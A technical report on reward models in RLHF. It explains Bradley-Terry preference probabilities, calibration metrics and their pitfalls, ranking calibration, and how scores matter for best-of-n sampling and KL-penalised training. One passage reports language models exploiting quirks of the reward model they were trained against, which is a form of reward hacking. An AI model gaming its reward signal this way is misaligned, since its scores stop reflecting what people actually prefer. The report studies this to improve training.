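# Calibration of Reward Models: Ranking, Preference Strength, Fairness and the Limits of Post-Processing

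## How a reward model turns comparisons into probabilities

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score, which should be higher for responses that people prefer. Much of what makes an answer good (its tone, its clarity, how much it explains) is hard to write down as a rule, but a person who sees two answers side by side can usually pick the better one. Developers of AI chatbots therefore train the reward model on many thousands of these choices, so that it can score responses that nobody has read.

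Under the standard training method, the difference between two responses' scores implies a probability that a person would prefer the first to the second. The model is well calibrated if these probabilities match how often people prefer the first response, so that they prefer it in about 70% of the pairs to which the model assigns 0.7. A reward model can be poorly calibrated even if it picks the better response nearly every time.

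Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its responses higher (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). RLHF was central to the first ChatGPT. Today it is one of several training stages, alongside newer methods that reward a model for answers a program can check.

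### Collecting the comparisons

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and influential data collection at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks, held open-ended written conversations with a language model. At each of the model's turns, the worker saw two responses, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation. In a separate task, workers tried to draw harmful behaviour out of the model and picked the more harmful response. The first batch held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons, about four per conversation. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

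The workers could also say how strongly they preferred one response. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons marked with the weakest preference and otherwise ignored this information, so every remaining comparison counted equally as a win or loss. Annotation forms often offer a scale of five or eight points, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert notes that developers typically reduce the answer to a binary label before training. A reward model trained on these labels can learn the strength of a preference only from how often people choose one kind of response over another. Dropping the weakest preferences also removes close calls, so the frequencies in the remaining data are probably more lopsided than they would be for arbitrary pairs.

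People also disagree a good deal. The Anthropic researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, which they called poor. If every pair were equally contested and both groups judged alike, this rate would mean that each person chose the more popular response with a probability of only about 0.75. A probability of 0.95 would produce about 90% agreement. Real pairs vary, but a reward model that gave near-certain probabilities to most pairs of this sort would overstate how much people agree.

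*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, lists expert raters, other AI systems and automatic checkers as sources of labels besides ordinary people. A preference probability refers to the judges who supplied the labels and may be wrong for anyone else.

### From scores to probabilities

Developers usually build a reward model by adding a small output layer to a language model that already follows instructions. This layer converts the network's internal state at the end of a response into a single number, the score. They run the network once on each response in a pair, and the reward margin is the first score minus the second.

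The link from margin to probability is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength and takes the probability that A beats B to be A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength of a response is e raised to the power of its score r, the formula becomes the logistic function of the margin:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), where m = r(A) − r(B)

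A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a margin of 1 gives 0.73, and a margin of 2 gives 0.88. Each further unit adds less probability but always multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Chess Elo ratings use the same curve in different units, and a margin of 1 is worth about 174 Elo points by the conversion that Bai and colleagues give.

Training looks for scores under which the choices that people actually made come out as probable. Formally, developers minimise the average log loss, which for one pair is

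loss = −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

If the chosen response leads by 1, the loss is 0.31, and if it leads by 2, the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13. A confident mistake therefore raises the loss much more than a confident success lowers it, and this asymmetry is how a model can learn preference strength from yes-or-no labels. If people chose the first kind of response in 73 of 100 similar pairs, a margin of 0 on all of them gives an average loss of 0.69, a margin of 2 gives 0.67, and a margin of 1 gives 0.58. This is the lowest achievable average, because a margin of 1 implies a probability of 0.73, which matches how often people chose that response.

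The argument depends on having many similar pairs. A single comparison has one winner, so widening the margin always lowers its loss. Similar pairs that went the other way keep the margin in check. A large network trained repeatedly on the same data can memorize individual pairs, and its margins may then grow beyond what the frequencies support. According to Lambert, most developers make only one pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

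The formula also assumes that a single score per response is enough to predict every comparison. If A scores 1 point higher than B and B scores 1 point higher than C, then A must score 2 points higher than C, so the model has to assign a probability of 0.88 to A being preferred to C, whatever people think of that pair. Human preferences may not fit this pattern. Some people may like A for its brevity and C for its warmth, and one number per response cannot capture both. *From Approximation to Emergence* accordingly treats the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process, and Lambert calls it a useful approximation that often works well.

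### Why a single score is not a probability

Suppose two responses to a prompt have scores of 3 and 2. The margin is 1 and the preference probability is 0.73. Now add 100 to both. The scores are 103 and 102, the margin is still 1, and the probability is still 0.73. In general

(r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B)

so the constant c disappears before the logistic function comes into play. The log loss depends on the scores only through the margin, so it cannot tell the two sets of scores apart either. The constant may even differ from prompt to prompt, a point that *From Approximation to Emergence* states as a formal proposition, because people only ever compare responses to the same prompt.

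The comparisons therefore don't determine where zero lies. If an answer about taxes scores 4 and a poem scores 1, we can't conclude that the answer is better than the poem, and neither score is a probability. Bai and colleagues faced this problem when they tested their reward models for gender bias. Because the scores had no direct meaning, they compared how much the score changed when they swapped a male term for a female one with how much it changed when they swapped two terms for the same gender.

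Multiplying the scores, by contrast, changes the probabilities. Doubling the scores of 3 and 2 gives 6 and 4. The same response wins, but the margin rises from 1 to 2 and the implied probability from 0.73 to 0.88. If people choose the first response 73% of the time, the doubled model ranks the pair correctly but overstates the preference. Doubling every score a reward model produces would not affect its ranking accuracy but would change every probability other than 0.5.

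### How developers use the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The language model doesn't change. Bai and colleagues used this method, most often with n = 16, to produce better responses for their crowdworkers to compare.

Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the language model. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring text more likely. The danger is that the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement. Pushed hard enough, a language model can drift into text that scores well and that people do not like. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximise

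average score − β × (divergence from the starting model)

The divergence here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is large when the new model puts a lot of probability on text to which the starting model gave very little. β controls how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt again makes no difference, because it shifts the average score by the same amount whatever the language model writes.

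The penalty does not remove the danger. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained language models against one reward model while tracking their scores under the other. The two reward models gave similar average scores up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used for training gave higher average scores than the held-out one, which suggests that the language models were exploiting quirks of the reward model they were trained against.

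### Three demands on a reward model

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, February 2026) sets out three requirements for a good reward model. The model should be ordinal, giving the higher score to the response people prefer. It should be cardinal, capturing the strength of the preference, so that an overwhelming favourite and a slight one receive different probabilities. And it should be fair, meaning roughly that its handling of preferences should not depend on an attribute such as sex or race, whether the attribute belongs to someone in the prompt or to the user. The paper proposes to meet all three requirements by adding fairness constraints to the reward model's training. The rest of this report examines whether the requirements are compatible and what it takes to meet them.

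Calibration makes the second demand precise. A reward model is calibrated if, for every probability p, people prefer the first response in a share p of the pairs to which the model assigns p. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) derives this definition as the two-item case of a general theory of calibrated rankings. Bai and colleagues had already tested reward models for calibration by grouping held-out pairs by margin and comparing how often people had chosen the higher-scoring response with how often the logistic formula predicts they would. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons matched the prediction very well. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident, meaning that people chose the higher-scoring response somewhat more often than predicted.

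Calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking or equal treatment of different groups of users. A model that assigns 0.5 to every pair is perfectly calibrated if the two responses come in random order, but it is useless for choosing between them. The doubled scores above had the opposite problem, since they ranked well but were not calibrated. Averages can also hide errors. Suppose that half the pairs at 0.7 come from one group of users, who prefer the first response 80% of the time, and half come from another group, who prefer it 60% of the time. The overall share is 70%, so the model is calibrated on these pairs, although its probability is wrong for both groups.

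### Other things called calibration

Thies and colleagues point out that the RLHF literature uses "calibration" in several senses. A method that improves calibration in one sense may not improve preference probabilities.

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, work with a technique that trains the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They call the reward implicit in the language model's probabilities calibrated when it equals the true reward up to a fixed scale, which determines the constant that comparisons leave open. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), calibrating means estimating how much of a score comes from the length of a response and removing that part. *CHARM* (2025) aligns a reward model's scores with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming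 Overconfidence in LLMs*, use calibration to mean the match between the confidence a chatbot expresses in its answers and how often those answers are correct. They found that reward models tend to score a response higher when it comes with a high confidence rating, even if the response is bad.

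## Measuring calibration error on preference pairs

Evaluators test a reward model's calibration on groups of held-out pairs with similar predicted probabilities, because a single pair can't show whether a probability is right. If the model gives a response a 0.7 probability of being preferred and the person picks the other one, the model may still be right, since 0.7 means that people should pick the other response 30% of the time.

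### From a diagram to a single number

Each pair has a label y, which is 1 if the person preferred the response listed first and 0 otherwise, and p is the model's preference probability for that first response. Evaluators usually compare y and p with a reliability diagram, a bar chart that *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) credits to work by Murphy and Winkler in 1977. The evaluator divides the range of p from 0 to 1 into bins, often ten of equal width, and draws a bar for each bin at the height of its average label. If the model is calibrated, the bars end on the diagonal. If the pairs between 0.7 and 0.8 have an average probability of 0.76 and an average label of 0.66, the bar ends 0.10 below the diagonal, and the model is overconfident on those pairs.

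Three common measures compress the diagram into one number. Write gap for the absolute difference between average probability and average label in a bin, and weight for the bin's share of all pairs. Then

expected calibration error (ECE) = sum over bins of weight × gap

maximum calibration error = the largest gap in any bin

root-mean-square calibration error = √(sum over bins of weight × gap²)

Suppose 90% of the pairs fall in bins with a gap of 0.02 and the other 10% in a bin with a gap of 0.30. The ECE is only 0.048, even though the model is badly miscalibrated on a tenth of the pairs. The maximum calibration error is 0.30, which reveals the problem, but it depends on a single bin that may be nearly empty. With five pairs in a bin, chance alone can easily move the observed share by 0.2. The root-mean-square error is 0.097. It gives large gaps more weight than the ECE does, but still takes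 every bin into account. All three measures discard the sign of the gap, so the evaluator needs the diagram to tell overconfidence from underconfidence.

The Brier score does without bins:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, describe the Brier score as the sum of the mean squared calibration error and a "sharpness" term, which measures how uncertain the outcome remains once the model's probability is known. The sharpness term is small when pairs given the same probability nearly always have the same outcome. If a model assigns 0.75 to a set of pairs and people prefer the first response in 75% of them, the calibration error is zero, but the Brier score on those pairs is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, note that perfect calibration does not usually bring the Brier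 score to zero. A high score may mean that the probabilities are bad or that people disagree about the pairs, so Brier scores from different datasets are hard to compare.

### When the preferred response always comes first

Preference datasets usually store each comparison as a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. This order is harmless in training because the loss uses the probability of the chosen response. In a calibration test, it causes an easily missed error. If the evaluator always lists the chosen response first, every label is 1, so the observed frequency in every bin is 1 and any predicted probability below 1 counts as miscalibrated.

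Take a model that gives its favourite response a probability of 0.9 on each of 100 pairs, and suppose people agree with it on 75 of them. With the winner listed first, the model has assigned 0.9 to the first response in 75 pairs and 0.1 in the remaining 25. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.9, and

winner-first ECE = 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

The correct calibration error is 0.15, because the model gave its favourites a 90% chance of winning and they won 75% of the time. A second model with the same favourites that assigns them 0.75 is perfectly calibrated, yet its winner-first ECE is 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. The faulty test therefore gives the overconfident model a better score than the calibrated one.

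When every label is 1, no prediction can exceed its label, so the ECE reduces to one minus the average probability the model gave to the winner. For a model that is right 75% of the time and always gives its preferred response probability q, the ECE is 0.75 − 0.5q. The measured error falls as q rises, and is lowest when the model is always certain.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, proposed a simple fix in which the evaluator enters each pair twice, once with the winner first and label 1, and once with the winner second and label 0. In the example, this symmetrized evaluation set has 200 entries. The 0.9-model gives 0.9 to 100 of them, of which 75 have label 1, and 0.1 to the other 100, of which 25 have label 1. The gap between the prediction and the fraction with label 1 is 0.15 in both groups, so the ECE is also 0.15. The table adds two extreme models for comparison.

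| Probability given to the favourite | Accuracy | Winner-first ECE | Symmetrized ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 75% | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 0.75 | 75% | 0.375 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 (no favourite) | 50%, by guessing | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

Swapping the two responses changes neither the Brier score nor the log loss. For example, a prediction of 0.9 with label 1 becomes 0.1 with label 0, and the Brier score stays the same because (0.9 − 1)² equals (0.1 − 0)². An evaluator who suspects a winner-first error in a published ECE can therefore still rely on both scores.

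The evaluator can avoid doubling the data by recording only the probability of the response the model favours, which is never below 0.5, and comparing it with how often that response won. Shen and colleagues point out that this gives the same ECE as their method, which only fills in the other half of the diagram. Anthropic's 2022 calibration test, described in the previous section, recorded only the favoured response's probability and so avoided the winner-first error.

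However, symmetrizing adds no evidence. A hundred pairs are still a hundred observations, and error bars computed as if there were 200 would be too narrow. Symmetrizing also makes the diagram look unusual, because each half mirrors the other through the central point. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, explains this look in an appendix. Overconfidence flattens the curve, with bars above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, while underconfidence bends it into an S. If the number of bins is odd, the middle bin straddles 0.5 and contains both copies of every pair that falls in it, so its average probability and average label are both exactly 0.5 and its gap is always zero. An even number of equal-width bins avoids this.

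Papers often do not make clear which method they use. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, were among the first to apply ECE to reward models. They tested models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on five preference datasets, using ten bins, and reported that better-calibrated reward models led to better-aligned language models. Their formula compares accuracy with confidence, defined as the probability of the chosen response under the logistic function from the training loss. Taken literally, the formula has a variant of the same fault, because every pair above 0.5 is correct by definition and every pair below 0.5 is wrong. The 0.9-model in the example would have an ECE of 0.10 and the calibrated one 0.25. If the code followed the formula, the reported link between calibration and alignment may partly be a link between confidence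 and alignment.

In a more recent case, from robotics-style control tasks, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) always puts the preferred item second, so every label is 1, and its reliability diagrams cover only half the probability range. This is harmless if the diagrams plot the probability the model assigns to the item it scores higher, but misleading if they plot the probability it assigns to the item labelled as preferred.

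### Low error without useful information

The last row of the table shows that ECE can mislead even when the evaluator computes it correctly. The model that always answers 0.5 is useless, but its symmetrized ECE is exactly zero on any dataset, because half the labels in a symmetrized set are always 1. Park and colleagues describe this as rewarding "predictor collapse". Evaluators therefore need a second metric alongside ECE. Accuracy is enough to spot a useless model, but a proper scoring rule combines calibration and informativeness in one number. A scoring rule is proper if a model gets its best expected score by reporting the true probability, as with the Brier score and log loss.

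The calibrated, informative model has the best Brier score in the table, 0.1875. The always-certain and always-undecided models both score 0.25, although the first ranks well and the second can't rank at all. A good Brier score also doesn't guarantee calibration. A model that is always certain and right on 95% of pairs has a Brier score of 0.05, far better than the calibrated model's, despite a calibration error of 0.05. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) recommends plotting calibration and sharpness together for this reason, after finding that diagrams without sharpness made it difficult to choose between two recalibration methods.

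An experiment by Shen and colleagues shows how misleading ECE can be on its own. They trained reward models on four public preference datasets after swapping the chosen and rejected responses in some of the pairs. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, depending on the dataset and model size, but their calibration appeared to improve. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model trained on UltraFeedback, a large set of AI-labelled comparisons, ECE on the benchmark RewardBench fell from 0.183 with clean labels to 0.086 with 30% of them flipped.

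The arithmetic of flipping explains why. If a share p of the original labels favour the first response, then after flipping 30% of them at random the share is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

Flipping 30% of the labels at random turns a preference of 0.95 into 0.68 and leaves a preference of 0.5 unchanged. A model trained on the noisy labels therefore learns probabilities closer to 0.5, a concentration that Shen and colleagues observed across models and datasets. Suppose the original model gave 0.95 to pairs on which it was right 75% of the time, a gap of 0.20. If the noise lowers the probability to 0.68 and accuracy holds, the gap shrinks to 0.07 and the model is now underconfident. The noise offsets some of the overconfidence without adding information about preferences, much as temperature scaling does by dividing every margin by a constant, and it would make a well-calibrated model worse.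 At 50% noise the labels carry no information, the probabilities collapse to about 0.5, and the ECE approaches zero.

### How the choice of bins biases the result

ECE depends on bins that the evaluator chooses, and the choice can push the result either way.

Wide bins can hide errors because overestimates and underestimates in the same bin cancel out. In a bin from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, the model might give half the pairs a probability of 0.62 when people prefer the first response in 78% of them, and the other half a probability of 0.78 when people prefer it in 62%. The average probability and the average label are both 0.70, so the gap is zero, although the model is off by 0.16 on every pair. Kumar and colleagues proved that, given unlimited data, binning never overstates the true calibration error, and that for any fixed set of bins there are cases in which the binned error is zero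 and the true error is at least 0.49. They also measured the error of a recalibrated image classifier on 25,000 images. Fifteen bins, a common choice, gave an error of about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as high.

Narrow bins hold few pairs, so chance alone can produce calibration error. If a perfectly calibrated model assigns 0.75 to 100 pairs, the observed share will differ from 0.75 by about 0.035 on average, and with 25 pairs by about 0.07. These chance gaps don't cancel out, because ECE adds up their absolute values. On a test set of a few hundred pairs, an ECE of 0.03 may be indistinguishable from zero. Small differences between two models' ECEs may also be due to chance.

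Part of the remedy is to put the same number of pairs in each bin, because equal-width bins can be almost empty when a model's probabilities cluster near 0.5 or near certainty. Kumar and colleagues borrowed a correction from weather forecasting that reduces the bias from sampling noise. They showed that the number of samples the corrected estimate needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, while the ordinary estimate's requirement grows in proportion to the number of bins. An evaluator can therefore use finer bins with the same data.

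Smooth ECE, a measure by Błasiok and Nakkiran, avoids bins altogether. At each point on the probability scale, it averages the differences y − p of nearby predictions, with weights that fall off with distance along a bell curve. A small change in a prediction therefore doesn't abruptly change which others it is averaged with. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes two refinements. The bell curve reflects back at 0 and 1, where there are no neighbours on one side, and the method searches for the curve width that equals the resulting error, so the evaluator has nothing to tune. However, when *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) plotted its results both ways, the smoothed and binned diagrams mostly agreed.

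Finer bins and smoothing cannot separate errors that occur at the same predicted probability. In the previous section's example, a model assigned 0.7 to two groups of users whose true rates were 0.8 and 0.6. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) built a similar artificial dataset with three clusters of inputs. The model's probabilities were correct in the first cluster, but the true log-odds were one unit higher than the model's in the second and one unit lower in the third. Where such a model assigns 0.73, the true rates are 0.73, 0.88 and 0.50. These average 0.70, so the overall reliability diagram looks nearly perfect.

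They then trained a network to arrange inputs so that neighbours had errors in the same direction, and averaged the errors locally. The method had no access to the cluster labels or the true probabilities, but its estimated errors correlated at 0.95 with the real ones. When they applied it to the predictions of twelve language models on four benchmarks, they found such hidden errors in many cases, although some models were off by about the same amount everywhere. Nobody appears to have run the same search on reward models, but these also cover many subjects and kinds of user, so a low overall ECE is weak evidence that their probabilities are well calibrated for any particular subject or kind of user.

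### What the observed frequency refers to

Most preference datasets contain one label per pair. That label is a single draw from the mix of opinions about the pair, so it can't show how opinion is divided. If a model assigns 0.7 to each of 100 pairs, 70% of people might prefer the first response on every pair, or everyone might prefer the first response on 70 pairs and the second on the other 30. With one label per pair, about 70 labels favor the first response in both cases, so the model appears calibrated. But 0.7 describes how people feel about any given pair only in the first case.

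With several annotators per pair, the evaluator can tell the two cases apart by comparing each probability with the fraction of annotators who preferred the first response. Given enough annotators, the average squared difference would be 0 in the first case and 0.21 in the second. With few annotators, the fractions are rough. Three people can produce only 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and even with ten, the standard error is about 0.14 when the true share is 0.7. Thies and colleagues cite work by Halpern and others (2025) that builds on such fractions by training several reward models together so that their combined prediction matches the spread of annotators' opinions.

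Repetition is much easier when a computer can check the outcome. Park and colleagues studied process reward models, which score the intermediate steps of a solution to a problem, such as one in mathematics. Each score can be read as the probability that the language model will reach the correct answer from that point. To test the scores, they had the language model continue each partial solution many times and measured how often it reached the correct answer. Current process reward models often overestimated the chance of success, especially when the language model was weak or the problems were harder than those used in training. The same approach can't work for preferences, because no program can generate new human opinions about a pair.

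The source of the labels also matters. Benchmarks such as RewardBench contain pairs in which one response is labeled correct and the other wrong, so ECE on them measures how well confidence matches correctness. A reward model that faithfully reproduced human disagreement could look underconfident on such a benchmark. If, on each pair, 70% of people would pick the correct response, the model would give that response a probability of 0.7, rank every pair correctly, and have an ECE of 0.30.

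### Rankings of three or more responses

Best-of-n sampling chooses among many responses, and some benchmarks present four at a time. The Plackett-Luce model, the standard extension of the Bradley-Terry model, converts a reward model's scores for these responses into probabilities for whole rankings. It fills a ranking from the top. Each response comes first with a probability equal to its share of the total strength, and the model then removes the winner and repeats the calculation with the rest. If A, B and C have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, the probability of the ranking A, B, C is 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3.

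Thies and colleagues define several levels of calibration for models that predict a probability for each possible order of a set of responses. A model has full-ranking calibration if, among all prompts for which it predicts the same list of probabilities, each order occurs as often as predicted. Pairwise calibration requires this only for the order of any two responses. Top-k calibration requires it only for which responses fill the first k places and in what order. For k = 1, that means the probability that each response is the best.

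Full-ranking calibration implies both pairwise and top-k calibration. The probability that A beats B is the sum of the probabilities of all rankings that place A above B, so if each of these is right, their sum is too. The converse fails because errors in the rankings' probabilities can cancel when added. Pairwise and top-k calibration do not imply each other. The table below combines two of the paper's counterexamples. In both, all six rankings of three responses are equally common in reality.

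| | True frequency | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A, C, B | 1/6 | 1/12 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| B, C, A | 1/6 | 1/12 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| C, B, A | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **A above B** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **A above C** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **B above C** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **A first** | 1/3 | 5/12 | 1/3 |
| **B first** | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
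| **C first** | 1/3 | 5/12 | 1/3 |

Model X gets every pair right but every ranking wrong, including which response comes first. Model Y gets every pair wrong but ranks the correct response first.

A reward model that gives each response a single score cannot produce the column for Model X, because probabilities of 1/2 on every pair require equal scores, and equal scores make all six rankings equally likely. But people's real rankings could follow that column, with many people holding the order A, B, C and as many holding the reverse, so that B is usually in the middle. A reward model that gives all three responses the same score would then be calibrated on every pair, but it would predict that B comes first a third of the time, when B actually does so a sixth of the time. A pairwise test would miss this error, which matters for best-of-n sampling because that method depends on which response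 comes first.

Thies and colleagues tested calibration on two real datasets of people's rankings, one of films and one called "political". A method that trains a separate classifier for each pair of items had the best pairwise calibration, with help from a recalibration step. But when they converted its pairwise probabilities into a Plackett-Luce model, the resulting predictions for rankings were poorly calibrated.

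ECE becomes less informative as rankings get longer. Four responses have 24 possible orders and five have 120. The 15 films in the film dataset have more than a trillion, of which only 260 occur in the data. Each order receives such a tiny probability that the gaps ECE measures are close to zero however poor the model is. Thies and colleagues therefore suggest testing pairs first and moving on to longer rankings only if the pairs pass. They give an ECE above 0.1 on pairs as an example of a clear failure.

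### How current reward models measure up

*RewardUQ* reports the broadest recent measurements on preference pairs. It compares four methods that attach an uncertainty range to each score, such as training several output layers and measuring how much they disagree. The underlying language models have 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and the training sets contain about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons. On a symmetrized version of the RewardBench test set, the expected calibration error (ECE) was typically below 0.1.

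Before the final test, the researchers tried many training settings on held-out UltraFeedback pairs and discarded those with an ECE above 0.05, or with an error above 0.01 in the upper and lower bounds on the probabilities. From the rest, they chose the one with the best score on a measure that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. The results therefore describe reward models selected for calibration, and models selected for accuracy alone may do worse. An ECE just under 0.1 is also not especially small. A model that assigned 0.8 to responses that win 70% of the time would have about the same ECE.

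Shen and colleagues' figure of 0.183 is roughly comparable, because it also comes from a model trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench with both orders of each pair. The newer models do better on this measure, but the selection rule, the newer base models and the averaging of several predictions could each explain part of the improvement. The low figures in *RewardUQ* are somewhat more impressive because it computes the ECE within each of RewardBench's four categories and then averages, which stops errors in one category from cancelling those in another.

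The paper's findings on overconfidence are less clear. In the reliability diagrams, a 0.6-billion-parameter model places most of its probabilities near 0.5 and is slightly overconfident when it is more certain. Elsewhere, the paper says its combined score improves less and less with model size because larger models are overconfident. That claim rests on a different measurement, which counts a prediction as confident when the uncertainty ranges of the two scores don't overlap. As models grow, confident mistakes decrease more slowly than confident successes increase. This result concerns the uncertainty ranges, so it does not establish that the preference probabilities of larger models are worse calibrated.

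The error measure for the bounds penalises them only when the observed frequency falls outside them, so a model that always gave the range from 0 to 1 would score perfectly. Even so, one ensemble's error rose sharply at 32 billion parameters, which the researchers interpret as a sign of overfitting.

Other figures on RewardBench are not directly comparable. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an ECE of 5.2% for a new training objective against 26.7% for its baseline, but it measures calibration on three tiers of responses (bad, normal and good).

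Thies and colleagues measured calibration on choices among four responses, using the Bradley-Terry reward models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, where each prompt normally comes with one correct response and three wrong ones. They turned each model's four scores into probabilities of being the best response, pooled these over all prompts and positions, and computed the ECE with ten equal-width bins. Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate, and the ranking by ECE correlated strongly but not perfectly with the leaderboard ranking. The link between calibration and accuracy was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. The researchers suggest that in mathematics a small slip makes an otherwise good-looking response wrong, and a model's confidence is a poor indicator of whether the response contains one.

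These results are hard to interpret because the formula in the paper's appendix divides each raw score by the sum of the four scores, whereas the Plackett-Luce model requires e raised to the power of each score. For scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the correct probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, but raw scores give 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 and 0. Adding 100 to every score changes neither the preferences nor the correct probabilities, but the raw-score version then gives roughly 0.25 for each response. The main text refers to the Plackett-Luce model, so the appendix may just omit the exponential. If the computation followed the printed formula, however, the ECE values would depend on where each model's scores are centred, and their correlation with accuracy would be weak evidence about calibration.

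## When correct ranking is enough and when preference strength matters

A calibration error can do harm when developers rely on how far apart a reward model's scores are. When they use only the order of the responses, a model that ranks well is good enough, even if its probabilities are far off.

### Best-of-n sampling needs only the order

Suppose a language model writes four responses to a prompt and the reward model gives them scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Best-of-n sampling keeps the response that scored 3. Cubing the scores gives 27, 8, 1 and 0. This pushes the implied probability that people prefer the top response to the runner-up almost to 1, but the same response wins. If h is any strictly increasing function, then

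h(r(A)) > h(r(B)) exactly when r(A) > r(B)

so the response with the highest score keeps its place whatever h does to the margins.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n sampling, because a model that ranks every pair correctly always picks the best of the n responses. The proof doesn't cover imperfect models, for which the position of the errors matters. In the example, swapping either the top two or the bottom two responses leaves five of the six pairs correct, but only swapping the top two changes which response is picked.

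Margins don't affect how far best-of-n sampling drifts from the original language model either. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the language model writes them equally often. If A scores higher, the system returns A unless all n draws are B, so the probability of A is 1 − 0.5ⁿ. That is 0.75 for n = 2 and 0.94 for n = 4, whether A leads by 0.01 or by 10. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measure this drift as log n − (n − 1)/n, which depends only on n. The drift is about 1.8 for n = 16 and about 5 for n = 405.

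### Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty needs the margins

Reinforcement learning usually maximizes the average score minus β times the divergence from the starting model. The language model that does this best has a known formula, which Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, use as a starting point for training image generators:

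optimal probability of y = starting probability of y × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the score of response y, and Z is the sum of the numerators over all possible responses to the prompt, so the probabilities add up to 1.

The two-response case shows where the exponential comes from. Both responses start at 0.5 and A leads by a margin m. If the trained model writes A with probability p, the objective is, apart from a constant,

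p × m − β × [p log(2p) + (1 − p) log(2(1 − p))]

The slope of this expression with respect to p is m − β log(p/(1 − p)). It is zero when the odds p/(1 − p) equal e^(m/β), as in the general formula. The table shows the resulting probability of A.

| β | Margin 1 | Margin 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | almost 1 |

The reward models in both columns rank A above B, but at β = 1 one trained language model writes B in 27% of its answers and the other in 12%. With equal starting probabilities and β = 1, the trained model writes A exactly as often as the reward model predicts that people prefer it.

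In the bottom row, where the penalty is weak, preference strength matters little only because both responses were common to begin with. Suppose instead that the starting model writes A once for every million times it writes B. At β = 0.1, a margin of 1 multiplies the odds of A by about 22,000, which raises its probability to only about 2%. A margin of 2 multiplies the odds by about 485 million, which raises the probability to 99.8%. Much of what developers hope to gain from reinforcement learning is good answers that the starting model rarely writes, and the margin can determine whether the trained model writes them often or still rarely.

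### Errors of scale

Multiplying every reward by a constant k has the same effect on the optimal language model as dividing β by k, because

e^(k × r/β) = e^(r/(β/k))

In the table, for example, a margin of 2 at β = 1 gives the same 0.88 as a margin of 1 at β = 0.5. Developers usually choose β by trying several values and comparing the results, so if a reward model doubles every margin, they will tend to choose a β twice as large, perhaps without noticing the error.

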